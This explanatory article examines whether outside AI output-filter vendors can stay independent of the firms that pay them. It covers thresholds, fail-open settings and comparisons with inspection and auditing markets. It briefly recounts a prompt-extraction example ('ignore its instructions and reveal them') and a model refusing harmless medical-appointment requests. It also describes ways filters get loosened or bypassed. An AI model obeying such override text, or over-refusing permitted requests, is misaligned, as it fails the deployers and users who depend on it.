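# Financial and organizational independence of third-party AI output filtering services

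## What an outside output filter does and who pays for it

An output filter is software that checks the text or images an AI model produces and lets them through, changes them or blocks them before they reach the user. Filters are used in chatbots, image generators and the assistants that shops and banks put on their websites. Some companies build their own filter, while others rent one from a filter vendor, an outside company or non-profit that supplies and runs output filters.

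The firm that built the model, or the firm that offers it to users, usually pays the filter vendor. Both lose something when the filter blocks an answer, because a user gives up or a sale falls through. Accountants and factory inspectors have long faced the same problem of staying independent of the firms that pay them. Filter vendors have published many manuals and sales pages, which provide direct evidence of how the filters work. They have published very little about contracts and commercial pressure, so the best evidence on those subjects comes from comparable trades such as outsourced content moderation and paid inspection.

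### One request, from the user and back

In its simplest form, output filtering works as follows. The user sends a prompt, the model answers, a second model checks the answer, and the application shows or withholds it. Clark builds a small demonstration of this sequence for IBM in *LLM content moderation example with Granite Guardian*. In commercial products, the second model often belongs to another company, so the details of how the answer is handed over to it matter.

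Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* is the manual for a filter that the security company Check Point now sells. Its worked example is a shop's chatbot that takes orders and gives refunds. A user tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions and reveal them, and it does. Before the user sees the reply, the shop's application sends the filter the shop's instructions, the user's message and the chatbot's reply, each labeled by author, along with a project number that selects the rules to apply. The filter screens only the latest exchange and uses earlier messages as context. It does not screen the shop's instructions because it treats them as trusted.

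The filter returns a short response, mainly a field called "flagged" that is set to true or false. On request, it also lists each detector that ran, whether it found anything and with what confidence. The answer is still unchanged at this point, and the shop's application has to act on the flag. Lakera suggests blocking the exchange, warning the user or alerting the shop's security staff. The shop can also switch the project to Detect mode, in which "flagged" is false no matter what the detectors found. CrowdStrike, another security company that sells filtering, describes much the same arrangement, in which the customer uses the filter's response to decide whether to proceed, block or modify, though some of CrowdStrike's connectors apply the rules automatically.

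The verdict can be more binding at a gateway, a program that routes all of a company's AI requests through one point. Under LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, an interface that any vendor can build to, the gateway sends the filter the extracted text and images, any calls to outside tools, and some account identifiers. The filter returns one of three verdicts (blocked, no action, or intervened, the last with rewritten text), and the gateway enforces it. This interface supplies the full labelled conversation only for checks on requests, so a filter checking an answer may receive little besides the answer. Other connections provide more context. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* covers a filter from the security firm Gray Swan that assesses outputs together with the request.

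Many chatbots display text while the model is still producing it, and a filter that checks fragments will sometimes flag a harmless one. Lakera gives the example of a sentence about hobbies that reads "I like to kill" before continuing "time by playing video games". Stopping the sentence at "kill" would be a wrongful block, meaning that the filter stops a harmless output. The application can hold each piece until the filter clears it, which delays the text, or show each piece immediately and remove it if the filter flags it, by which time the user may have read it.

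Filters also break down. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, when the filter on its Azure cloud service is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, with an error note that the customer's application has to look for. LiteLLM blocks the traffic by default, though operators can change this, and its Gray Swan connection lets traffic through by default. Letting traffic through risks a missed harm, a harmful output that the filter fails to stop, while blocking it causes a run of wrongful blocks in every outage.

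When Microsoft's filter blocks an answer, it normally returns no text, only a code that gives the reason. The Lakera integration in Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, by default puts the message "Request blocked by Lakera Guard" where the model's answer would have been, in a format that the customer's software treats as an ordinary refusal. Blocks and the model's own refusals can therefore be mixed in a company's statistics, since the refusal rate, the share of requests that go unanswered, counts both.

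### Who is involved

The developer is the organization that builds the AI model, and the deployer is the one that offers users a product built on it. In the refund example, the deployer is the shop. The payer is whoever pays the filter vendor, which may be the developer, the deployer or someone else. The user sees the answer or the refusal. An output can also harm people outside the exchange.

Those outsiders are easy to forget because they never use the product. A person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake didn't write the prompt or agree to anything. Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025), a brochure from an American child-protection non-profit that markets detection software, reports that 1 in 17 teenagers say they have been a victim of deepfake nudes, and that 1 in 8 personally know someone who has been targeted.

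One company can hold several of these roles at once. OpenAI built the image generator in ChatGPT Images 2.5, offers the product, wrote the policy, runs the filter and measured the result. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, warns that the new generator's realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, and describes a filter that checks each finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the safeguards with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With one of the two underlying models, 1.09% of the prompts got such an image past the safeguards, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and the rest led to harmless pictures. Because every prompt aimed at a forbidden image, the figures don't measure how often the filter stops an ordinary request.

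### Two kinds of independence, four ways to pay

An outside vendor could break up that concentration of roles if it is independent both financially and organizationally. It is financially independent if its income does not depend on how strictly it filters for a given payer. It is organizationally independent if no developer or deployer owns it, appoints its leaders or directs its decisions. A vendor can have one kind of independence without the other. For example, a non-profit that no AI company controls may still depend on fees from a few AI companies. Neutral pricing does not guarantee financial independence either. Amazon charges for its filter by the amount of text checked, so it has no direct reason to prefer passing text to blocking it, but a customer who thinks it blocks too often can stop buying.

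Sometimes developers pay a vendor to check their own models. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports, based on OpenAI's own account to Thorn, that OpenAI uses Thorn's Safer software to detect and block child sexual abuse material in its models' outputs. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes using Thorn's classifier on user uploads and lists it among the company's real-time detection tools. Portnoff and Simpson's entry on OpenAI gives no price, so the claim that OpenAI pays is an inference from how Thorn markets Safer to AI companies.

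Here the vendor would need to be independent of the developer, which can end the arrangement. The French developer Mistral AI used to check uploaded images with Thorn's service but no longer does, and Portnoff and Simpson do not say why. IWF (2025) announced that Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, had joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity with more than 200 member organizations, and that membership brings access to the charity's safety tools. With that many members, the charity probably depends less on any one of them than a vendor does on a large customer.

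The deployer pays for Lakera's filter. The deployer also pays for *WonderFence*, from Alice (formerly ActiveFence), whose product page describes a filter configured to the customer's application and policies. Such a vendor has to be independent of the deployer to resist pressure over strictness, and independent of the developer to give a disinterested view of the model. A contract with the deployer does not guarantee independence from the developer. Alice lists the model developers Amazon AGI, Cohere and NVIDIA among its customers and partners, so a deployer who hires Alice to check a Cohere model is hiring a company with a business interest in Cohere.

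Deployers can also switch filters easily. LiteLLM lists some fifty add-ons for its gateway, most of them filters, including free tools and products from outside vendors and cloud companies. A company that already runs the gateway can move from one to another largely by editing a configuration file.

A cloud platform may instead bundle a filter with the models it hosts. Microsoft applies default filtering to all models on its Foundry platform except audio models. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, customers can adjust the severity at which the filter blocks content, but need Microsoft's approval to turn it off. That gives the platform more say than a vendor like Lakera has. But Microsoft also builds models and sells products based on them, so its filter by definition lacks organizational independence. The people who run the filter would need protection from the part of the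 company that sells access to models and from the outside developers whose models the platform hosts.

The roles overlap further in other products. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a platform filter that runs on Llama Guard, a free safety model from Meta, which also develops AI models. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* describes how to apply Amazon's filter to any text without calling the models on Amazon's platform. A deployer who uses it this way buys the otherwise bundled filter separately.

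Some filters are free for deployers. OpenAI, for example, bears the cost of its moderation endpoint, a service that classifies text and images by category of harm. Deployers use the results to enforce their own policies. The scores can arrive with a generated answer, but the model generates the answer regardless of them, so OpenAI tells deployers to review the scores before showing the answer to anyone. A deployer who checks an OpenAI model this way relies on OpenAI to assess its own product, so the check is not independent of the developer.

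A free service also lasts only as long as its owner funds it. Google, for example, decided to close Perspective API, its free tool for scoring comments. Llama Guard carries less of this risk because deployers can run their own copies, though they still rely on Meta's training to determine what the model flags.

### How a filter differs from an audit

An auditor examines a system and reports to others, such as a regulator, investors or the public. The report is useful to them only if the audited firm did not dictate it. A filter instead works inside the system, checking each answer and sending its verdicts to the customer. The customer usually sets the policy too. Alice trains a separate detector for each of the customer's policies, and AWS's filter compares text with topics, word lists and other rules that the customer has configured. Outsiders can sometimes catch a lenient auditor by comparing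 the report with later events. When a vendor loosens a filter, users see a few more answers, and nobody else necessarily learns of the change.

WonderFence logs every decision, and Alice advertises the log as an audit trail for the customer's legal and compliance teams. The log could also be useful to an auditor if the customer shared it.

Thorn comes close to doing both jobs, because it supplies software to OpenAI and also publishes the report in which OpenAI and ten other companies describe their progress on child safety. Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn did not independently confirm, investigate or audit what the companies reported. Companies that answered Thorn's survey could also choose whether Thorn would analyse the gap between their promises and their practice.

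### Whether a filter should be independent of its customer

There is a good argument for letting the deployer set the filter's policy. A deployer buys a filter to enforce its own rules, and it knows its users better than the vendor usually does. A medical service has to discuss injuries and show bodies in ways that a children's game must not. According to Portnoff and Simpson, even OpenAI, which bans child nudity, sets separate thresholds for cases such as medical images.

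Distance from the customer would also make the filter worse. Lakera warns that its default policy is strict and will probably flag too much for a live product. It asks customers for details of their use and of wrongful blocks so that its engineers can adjust the detectors. It says customers at full scale typically see a wrongful-block rate below 0.5% after that adjustment. The figure is self-reported, but it is believable that a vendor that refused such feedback would make more mistakes. On this view, the conflict worth removing is a developer judging its own work, and a vendor with no ties to the developer already removes it. Making the vendor independent of the deployer too would add no benefit and would leave the deployer with a supplier that ignores its instructions.

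For some of what filters do, this seems right. If a bank wants its chatbot to stay off the subject of rival banks, no one else has a stake in how faithfully the vendor obeys. The argument weakens once people who are not party to the contract rely on the filter. The teenager in a deepfake cannot read the deployer's settings or move to a stricter competitor. Users are only a little better placed. A chatbot can carry a respected vendor's filter in Detect mode, where it flags nothing to the application, and look the same from outside as one that blocks. (Detect mode has an honest purpose, since Lakera recommends it for measuring how the filter behaves before blocking starts. The manual establishes what a customer can do with it, which is a different matter from how many customers leave it on.)

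Some vendors already accept limits that the customer does not set. Microsoft's approval rule is one example. Microsoft also has a form that lets owners of song lyrics, articles and other texts request protection for their material, even if they are not Microsoft customers.

A deployer has its own reason to want a strict filter if a missed harm would bring legal penalties or a scandal that drives users away. In that case, a vendor that follows the deployer's instructions will also serve outsiders well enough. But if the harm falls only on someone else, such as a person shown in a generated image, the deployer has little reason to pay for strictness, and a vendor that follows its instructions will let the image through.

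## How a filter's strictness is set and who controls it

A deployer controls a filter mostly through its settings. The most important is usually the threshold, the risk score above which the filter blocks an output. Product manuals list the settings customers may change, but not what customers choose, so this section uses simple arithmetic with invented numbers to show how the choice affects everyone else.

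### Scores, levels and thresholds

Gray Swan's filter gives each exchange a score between 0 and 1, and LiteLLM's recommended configuration for it flags anything that scores 0.5 or more. If the customer lowers that threshold to 0.3, the filter also flags whatever scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Some of those additional outputs are harmful and some are not, so the filter misses fewer harmful outputs but wrongly blocks more harmless ones. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect, and reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires a better filter.

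Other suppliers offer a few named levels instead of a number. According to Check Point's *Policies*, part of the manual for the former Lakera filter, customers choose among four levels. L1 wrongly blocks very little, if anything. L4, which Check Point calls "paranoid", wrongly blocks more but misses very few harms. L4 is the default, so customers who change the level can only loosen the filter.

The names of the levels are easy to misread. In Amazon's filter, HIGH is the strictest strength and blocks an output even when the classifier has only LOW confidence that it is harmful, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. In Google Cloud's filter, a HIGH threshold is the most lenient because it flags only content rated harmful with high confidence. Microsoft's scale runs in the same direction as Google's, but a newer Microsoft overview labels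 the Low setting "least restrictive" even though it also says the setting flags content "at low severity and above", which makes it the strictest.

The scales also measure different things. Amazon's, Google's and Check Point's levels measure confidence, roughly the probability that an output breaks the policy. Microsoft's levels measure severity, or how bad the content is. A mildly insulting joke could score high on confidence but low on severity. By default, Microsoft blocks content of medium severity or worse.

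### The threshold that costs least

Suppose that the score p is a true probability, so that 4% of all outputs scored 0.04 really are harmful. Let a wrongful block cost 1 and a missed harm cost C, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking an output is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Letting the output through is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pC. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

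pC > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + C).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, C is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The worse a missed harm is, the lower the threshold should be. C also varies with the type of content, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each category.

A filter's scores are not necessarily probabilities. Lakera describes its confidence levels as indicating a probability, but LiteLLM's manual states only that a higher Gray Swan score means a violation is more likely. A customer can still apply the rule by having people check a sample of outputs at each score, then setting the threshold at the score where the share of harmful outputs reaches 1/(1 + C).

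The threshold under this rule depends on whose losses it includes. In a hypothetical image service, a missed harm causes a loss of 99, of which 9 falls on the payer through complaints and bad publicity and 90 falls on other people, such as those shown in the pictures. A wrongful block causes a loss of 1, all of it to the payer. The threshold should be 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, if everyone's losses are included, but 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, if only the payer's are.

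The two thresholds disagree about outputs that score between 1% and 10%. Suppose that 20,000 outputs fall in that range and 4% of them are harmful. At the payer's threshold, the filter lets all of them through, which spares 19,200 harmless outputs and releases 800 harmful ones. Compared with the 1% threshold, the results are:

| | Saved on wrongful blocks | Cost of missed harms | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
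| Payer | 19,200 | 800 × 9 = 7,200 | gains 12,000 |
| Others | 0 | 800 × 90 = 72,000 | lose 72,000 |
| Everyone together | 19,200 | 800 × 99 = 79,200 | lose 60,000 |

Nobody in this example has to be dishonest. The vendor may score every output correctly and publish excellent test results, and an auditor who checked the scores would find no errors. The payer has chosen the setting that suits it. A vendor that insisted on 1% would cost this customer 12,000, and the customer could go to a competitor.

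A more accurate filter would reduce the damage, because more outputs would score close to 0 or 1 and fewer would fall into the disputed range. If that range held 2,000 outputs instead of 20,000, and 4% were still harmful, other people would lose 7,200, but the payer would still prefer the wrong threshold.

The example also depends on the payer bearing all of the cost of a wrongful block but only an eleventh of the cost of a missed harm. If it bore an eleventh of both, a missed harm would again cost it 99 times as much as a wrongful block, and it would choose the 1% threshold out of self-interest. A payer that bears only a small share of the costs can therefore still set a sensible threshold, as long as it bears the same share of each.

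In practice, nobody knows C precisely. Two honest people could disagree by a factor of ten about how many lost sales are as bad as one deepfake of a teenager. This makes it hard to prove that the payer set a threshold to serve its own interests, since it can always say it estimated C differently.

### When the payer blocks too much

The same arithmetic can lead a payer to block too much. For example, a health chatbot's subscribers may have already paid for the year. If the filter withholds a harmless answer about a medicine, the subscriber loses most of the value, say 0.9, and the payer loses only 0.1. If courts also make the payer compensate victims in full, it bears the entire loss of 99 from a missed harm. Its best threshold is then 0.1/(0.1 + 99), or about 0.1%, while the threshold that counts everyone's losses is still 1%.

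If 20,000 outputs score between 0.1% and 1%, and 0.5% of them are harmful, the payer's filter stops 100 harmful outputs and 19,900 harmless ones. The payer gains a net 7,910, and its users lose 17,910. A vendor independent of this payer would set a more lenient filter. A vendor that always leaned towards strictness would not be neutral either, and in this case it would be giving the payer what it wanted.

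### What customers can change

Customers control most of the settings that matter. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six categories of harmful content, and the customer picks the strength of the filter. Google's customers can place an equivalent filter, Model Armor, around its Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, they choose a confidence level for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content, and decide whether the filter blocks content or only inspects it. Microsoft's customers can set each category separately for prompts and answers, and can add lists of forbidden words.

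| Filter | How the customer sets strictness | Logging without blocking | When the filter fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Azure) | Severity level for each category | Needs Microsoft's approval for the main harm categories | Answer goes out unfiltered |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Strength of the filter | Customer decides | Not covered in AWS's guide to these options |
| Google Cloud (Model Armor) | Confidence level for each category | Customer decides | Request continues unscreened |
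| Check Point | L1 to L4 for each policy | Customer decides | Not covered in the policy manual |
| Gray Swan, through LiteLLM | Any number from 0 to 1 | Customer decides | Request continues by default, but the customer can change this |

In an AWS example of these options, a customer turns off blocking to see what a violence filter would have done. The filter, set to HIGH strength, detects something with LOW confidence. AWS advises a customer who doesn't want to block such text to lower the strength to MEDIUM or LOW and repeat the test until the results are satisfactory. This is sensible advice for removing wrongful blocks, but a customer who merely wanted fewer blocks would follow the same steps.

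Check Point offers a simulator that compares how often each level would have flagged the customer's past traffic. The customer can see its likely block rate, the share of outputs that the filter stops, before changing anything. The block rate doesn't measure how many harmful outputs got through, and someone has to read a sample of what the filter passed to find out. Users tend to complain about wrongful blocks, so a customer who tunes the filter by block rate and complaints will know much more about wrongful blocks than about the harmful outputs that the filter missed.

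A published setting may not apply to a particular answer. Microsoft lets a customer's program override the usual filter configuration for a single request by naming a different one, except in chats that include images. LiteLLM has a similar option for Gray Swan's threshold, though it may require a paid license. On Microsoft's newer system, a filter assigned to an agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) completely replaces the filter on the underlying model.

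Google's customers can set a minimum strictness for a whole project, which Google calls floor settings. When a customer connects floor settings to the Gemini platform from the command line, the settings only inspect traffic until the customer turns on blocking. A configuration attached to a single request overrides them. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes a partial safeguard in which the system checks every new or modified configuration against the minimum, but the customer's own administrators set that minimum and can disable it. The arrangement could help a company's security department restrain its sales department, though it doesn't give Google or anyone else outside the company a say in the threshold.

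### Changes that need the supplier's approval

Microsoft is the exception in the table. Any customer can choose Microsoft's most lenient standard setting, which blocks only high-severity content. Only customers whom Microsoft classes as "managed" may apply for a more lenient filter, and Microsoft is not currently letting anyone join that group.

Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, describes how this affected one start-up that handles sensitive material. The company was using the most lenient standard setting, but the filter blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless, even after the company removed every phrase that might be misread. The company applied for modified filters, and Microsoft rejected the application with the reason "Unmanaged". This is a single complaint on a support forum, but it is consistent with Microsoft's published rule. The stated reason concerned the company's status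 as a customer, not the risk of its product. Withholding some settings limits what customers can do, and here the limit falls hardest on small firms, since the managed customers, who may apply for an exemption, are presumably larger and send more traffic.

Microsoft treats copyright differently. Any customer can switch off the detectors for copyrighted text and code, but in some cases doing so forfeits the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims over what the models produce. That customer then bears more of the cost when copyrighted material gets through, so it has reason to prefer a lower threshold. Microsoft also has a financial reason to catch this material, since it would have to pay for the claims, but no comparable promise covers people depicted in deepfakes.

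A lower threshold or an exemption can't remove every refusal. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* that a service refused requests about booking medical appointments even with the violence and self-harm filters at their most lenient setting. The reply was "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", whereas Microsoft's filter normally returns an error or a code. So the model itself may well have declined, in which case no filter setting would have helped.

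### What happens when the filter fails

A customer can also loosen a filter by deciding what happens when it fails or takes too long. If Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, Google's platform skips the check and continues, even if the filter is set to block. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened answers.

The default response to a filter failure varies between vendors, even at the same gateway. LiteLLM lets traffic through when Gray Swan's filter fails, but according to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, it blocks traffic when the filter from the security company Palo Alto Networks fails, unless the customer chooses "allow". Even with that setting, only temporary problems such as timeouts let traffic through, while faulty passwords and settings cause a block. The connection for Fiddler, another outside vendor, blocks traffic by default if the filter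 is unreachable, but lets it through by default if the filter responds and one of its internal checks fails.

The customer also decides how long to wait for the filter's verdict. LiteLLM waits 10 seconds for Palo Alto's filter by default and 30 seconds for Gray Swan's. Its sample configuration for customers who want high availability cuts Palo Alto's limit to 5 seconds and lets traffic through after that. These settings make a slow filter more lenient, even if its threshold stays at 1%. The effect is greatest for long answers if they take longer to check, as they do with Check Point's filter.

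The gateway marks an answer "unscanned" when Palo Alto's filter fails to check it, and it logs Gray Swan's failures, so a deployer could count the answers that went out unchecked. The contract determines whether the vendor or anyone else may see that count.

### Error rates fixed by a state

A government can limit how many mistakes a service may make without setting the filter's threshold itself. China does this in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on November 1, 2025. Under its test method, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These figures are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires services to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or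 unhealthy content, and to answer all others.

The appendix calls for two banks of at least 500 questions each, updated at least once a month. Examiners draw at least 300 questions at random from each bank and check the results by hand. With 300 questions from each, the model must refuse at least 285 of those it should refuse and at most 15 of those it should answer. If the bank is large, a model that wrongly refuses 7% of acceptable questions will still pass by chance about one time in ten.

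A limit on each side is useful because a company then risks failing on the questions it should refuse if it loosens its service too much, and on the others if it refuses too much to protect itself. The 5% limit would give the health chatbot's users some protection, whatever the payer's lawyers preferred.

It would do less about the image service. The questions a service must refuse are obvious cases, but the payer and the public disagreed about outputs with a 1% to 10% probability of harm. A company could pass the test by refusing the obvious cases and still choose its own threshold for the doubtful ones. The appendix also fixes the size and subjects of the question banks but not the questions, so whoever compiles a bank can make it easier or harder.

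The standard barely covers filter vendors. Its refusal test examines the model's own behavior, and its requirement that at least 90% of sampled outputs be free of listed risks applies before any further processing. A lenient filter added afterwards would not change the result. The standard requires services that run on a user's own device to screen outputs with tools such as keyword lists, but it sets no error rate for that screening. A rule meant to bind a filter vendor would have to require testing of the filter itself, including on borderline outputs, with a sample that neither the vendor nor the payer picked.

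Some of the regulated companies also helped write the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, considers it unclear whether China can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely its AI companies compete.

The state also has preferences. The must-refuse questions have to cover risks such as terrorism and ethnic hatred, but also incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image. The must-answer bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't avoid those subjects altogether. Fixed error rates take part of the decision away from the payer, but the body that writes the questions then decides what counts as a mistake.

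## What happens when the inspected party chooses and pays the inspector

A deployer that wants a looser filter can change the settings or switch vendors. The risk of losing customers gives vendors a reason to be lenient. Economists have measured the effect of similar pressure in vehicle testing, credit rating and pollution auditing, but their studies don't cover AI filters, so applying the findings to filter vendors is an inference.

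### How strict inspectors lose business

Suppose two inspectors charge the same fee and have 1,000 clients each. The strict one fails 20% of its clients every year and the lenient one fails 5%. Half the clients who fail go to the other inspector the next year. In the first year, the strict inspector loses 100 clients and gains 25. After ten years it has about 560 clients, and the number keeps falling toward 400, at which point it gains as many clients as it loses.

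The share of all clients who fail drops from 12.5% toward 8% because most of them now use the lenient inspector, even though neither inspector has changed its standards or taken a bribe. The strict inspector can stop losing clients by failing fewer of them, so it may lower its standards.

An inspector who considers passing a client that should fail can compare the gain with the risk. Let V be the profit from keeping the client, and d the amount by which a failure lowers the chance that the client comes back. Let q be the chance that someone catches and punishes the false pass, and L the inspector's loss if that happens. A false pass pays when

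dV > qL.

The client must be able to tell how strict the inspector is, because otherwise it has no reason to prefer a lenient one. Switching inspectors must be easy, or d will be close to zero. Punishment must be rare or mild enough to keep qL small.

Liability raises L if the inspector has to pay for harm it should have prevented. A regulator that rechecks inspections raises q. The effect of reputation depends on who chooses the inspector. An inspector known for honesty can charge more if the people who rely on its reports also choose it, but a reputation for leniency brings in business if the inspected firm chooses.

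### Vehicle emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, car dealers and gas stations to test vehicle emissions, and it fixes the fee they charge. The fee was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013). Stations couldn't compete on price, but they could attract drivers by passing their cars. Most stations also did repairs, so a satisfied driver could bring in far more than the test fee.

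Bennett's team used 28 million tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. For each station, they counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. They then compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area and year.

Each additional rival was associated with a 0.089 percentage point increase in the pass rate. About 7% of cars failed, so this is equivalent to roughly one failure in 80 becoming a pass. The first nearby rival probably had about three times that effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

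This is a small part of the problem. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Drivers can travel more than two blocks to find a lenient station, so even a station with no close neighbor faces some competition that the count of nearby rivals leaves out.

Two comparisons support the idea that fear of losing customers caused the extra passes. The sample included 442 stations that apparently belonged to city governments, universities and utilities and tested only their own fleets. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than other drivers to switch stations, and their cars' pass rates hardly changed when there were more competing stations.

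Competition also raised pass rates more when cheating was easier. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the stored codes beforehand. Erasing them also resets some of the car's self-checks, which stay incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from model year 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes worked better on older cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of newer cars.

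The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of what a station lost by failing a car. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return the next year. On average 42% of owners returned, so this is a drop of about 5 percentage points if the 11% is relative to that average. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed about $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and garages kept about half of that kind of revenue as gross margin. If returning owners brought all of that work to the station, failing a car would cost it about $50 a year, more than the test fee.

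The risk of punishment was modest. In 2010 the state revoked 66 inspection licenses and suspended 109, affecting roughly 2% of stations in total. Each station ran hundreds of tests a year, so the risk from any single false pass was much lower. If a station lost its license for one in every 10,000 false passes (a hypothetical rate), the license would have to be worth more than $500,000 for the risk to outweigh a gain of $50 per false pass.

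New stations reacted most strongly to competition, and Bennett's team describe them as leading a "race to the bottom", but the team's figures give some reason for caution about that description. With no rivals nearby, a station in its first year had a pass rate 0.96 percentage points below that of an established station. Each nearby rival narrowed the gap by 0.22 points, so new stations became more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals nearby, and about 94% of stations had fewer.

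Stations choose where to open, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't definitively prove cause and effect. But competition for customers is a simpler explanation than a hidden difference between areas with many stations and areas with few, which would have to affect older cars but not newer ones, and ordinary cars but not luxury ones.

### Credit ratings after a change of payer

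A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's once charged the investors who used its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

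Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a full category. This increase lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that gave Standard & Poor's a greater conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

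Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after the change. One possible reason is that a company shares more private information with an agency it has hired. This is compatible with the finding of higher ratings if issuer-pay gave agencies both better information and a reason to favor certain customers. A filter vendor could be in the same position. Lakera uses customers' reports of wrongful blocks to improve its detectors, so a close relationship with customers could make a filter more accurate while also making the vendor more willing to loosen it.

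Charging investors for ratings doesn't guarantee neutrality either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes research in which investor-paid ratings favored the positions those investors held. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better at spotting it.

A company can also get a flattering rating without any agency changing its standards. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* reports that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from agencies that already tend to rate the issuer favorably, especially when a bond has only one rating. Investors partly protect themselves by demanding higher interest on such bonds.

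### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers randomly assigned factories to different arrangements for hiring and paying auditors. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

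*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system produced unreliable reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. The researchers concluded that many auditors weren't taking all the required measurements. Their report for one of the study's funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because accurate reports didn't pay, much as the strict inspector loses clients in the example.

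The experiment covered 473 plants during 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 of them under a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. They chose each treated plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $960) from a central pool raised for the study. Engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting unannounced, typically about ten days later, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

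In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees, so the bonus did not raise the total cost of the audits.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old arrangement, which gave these results:

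| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more particulate readings in that range than the back-checks found.

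Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at treated plants than at the others. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the results, since the same firms behaved differently under different terms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution directly and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the overall reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

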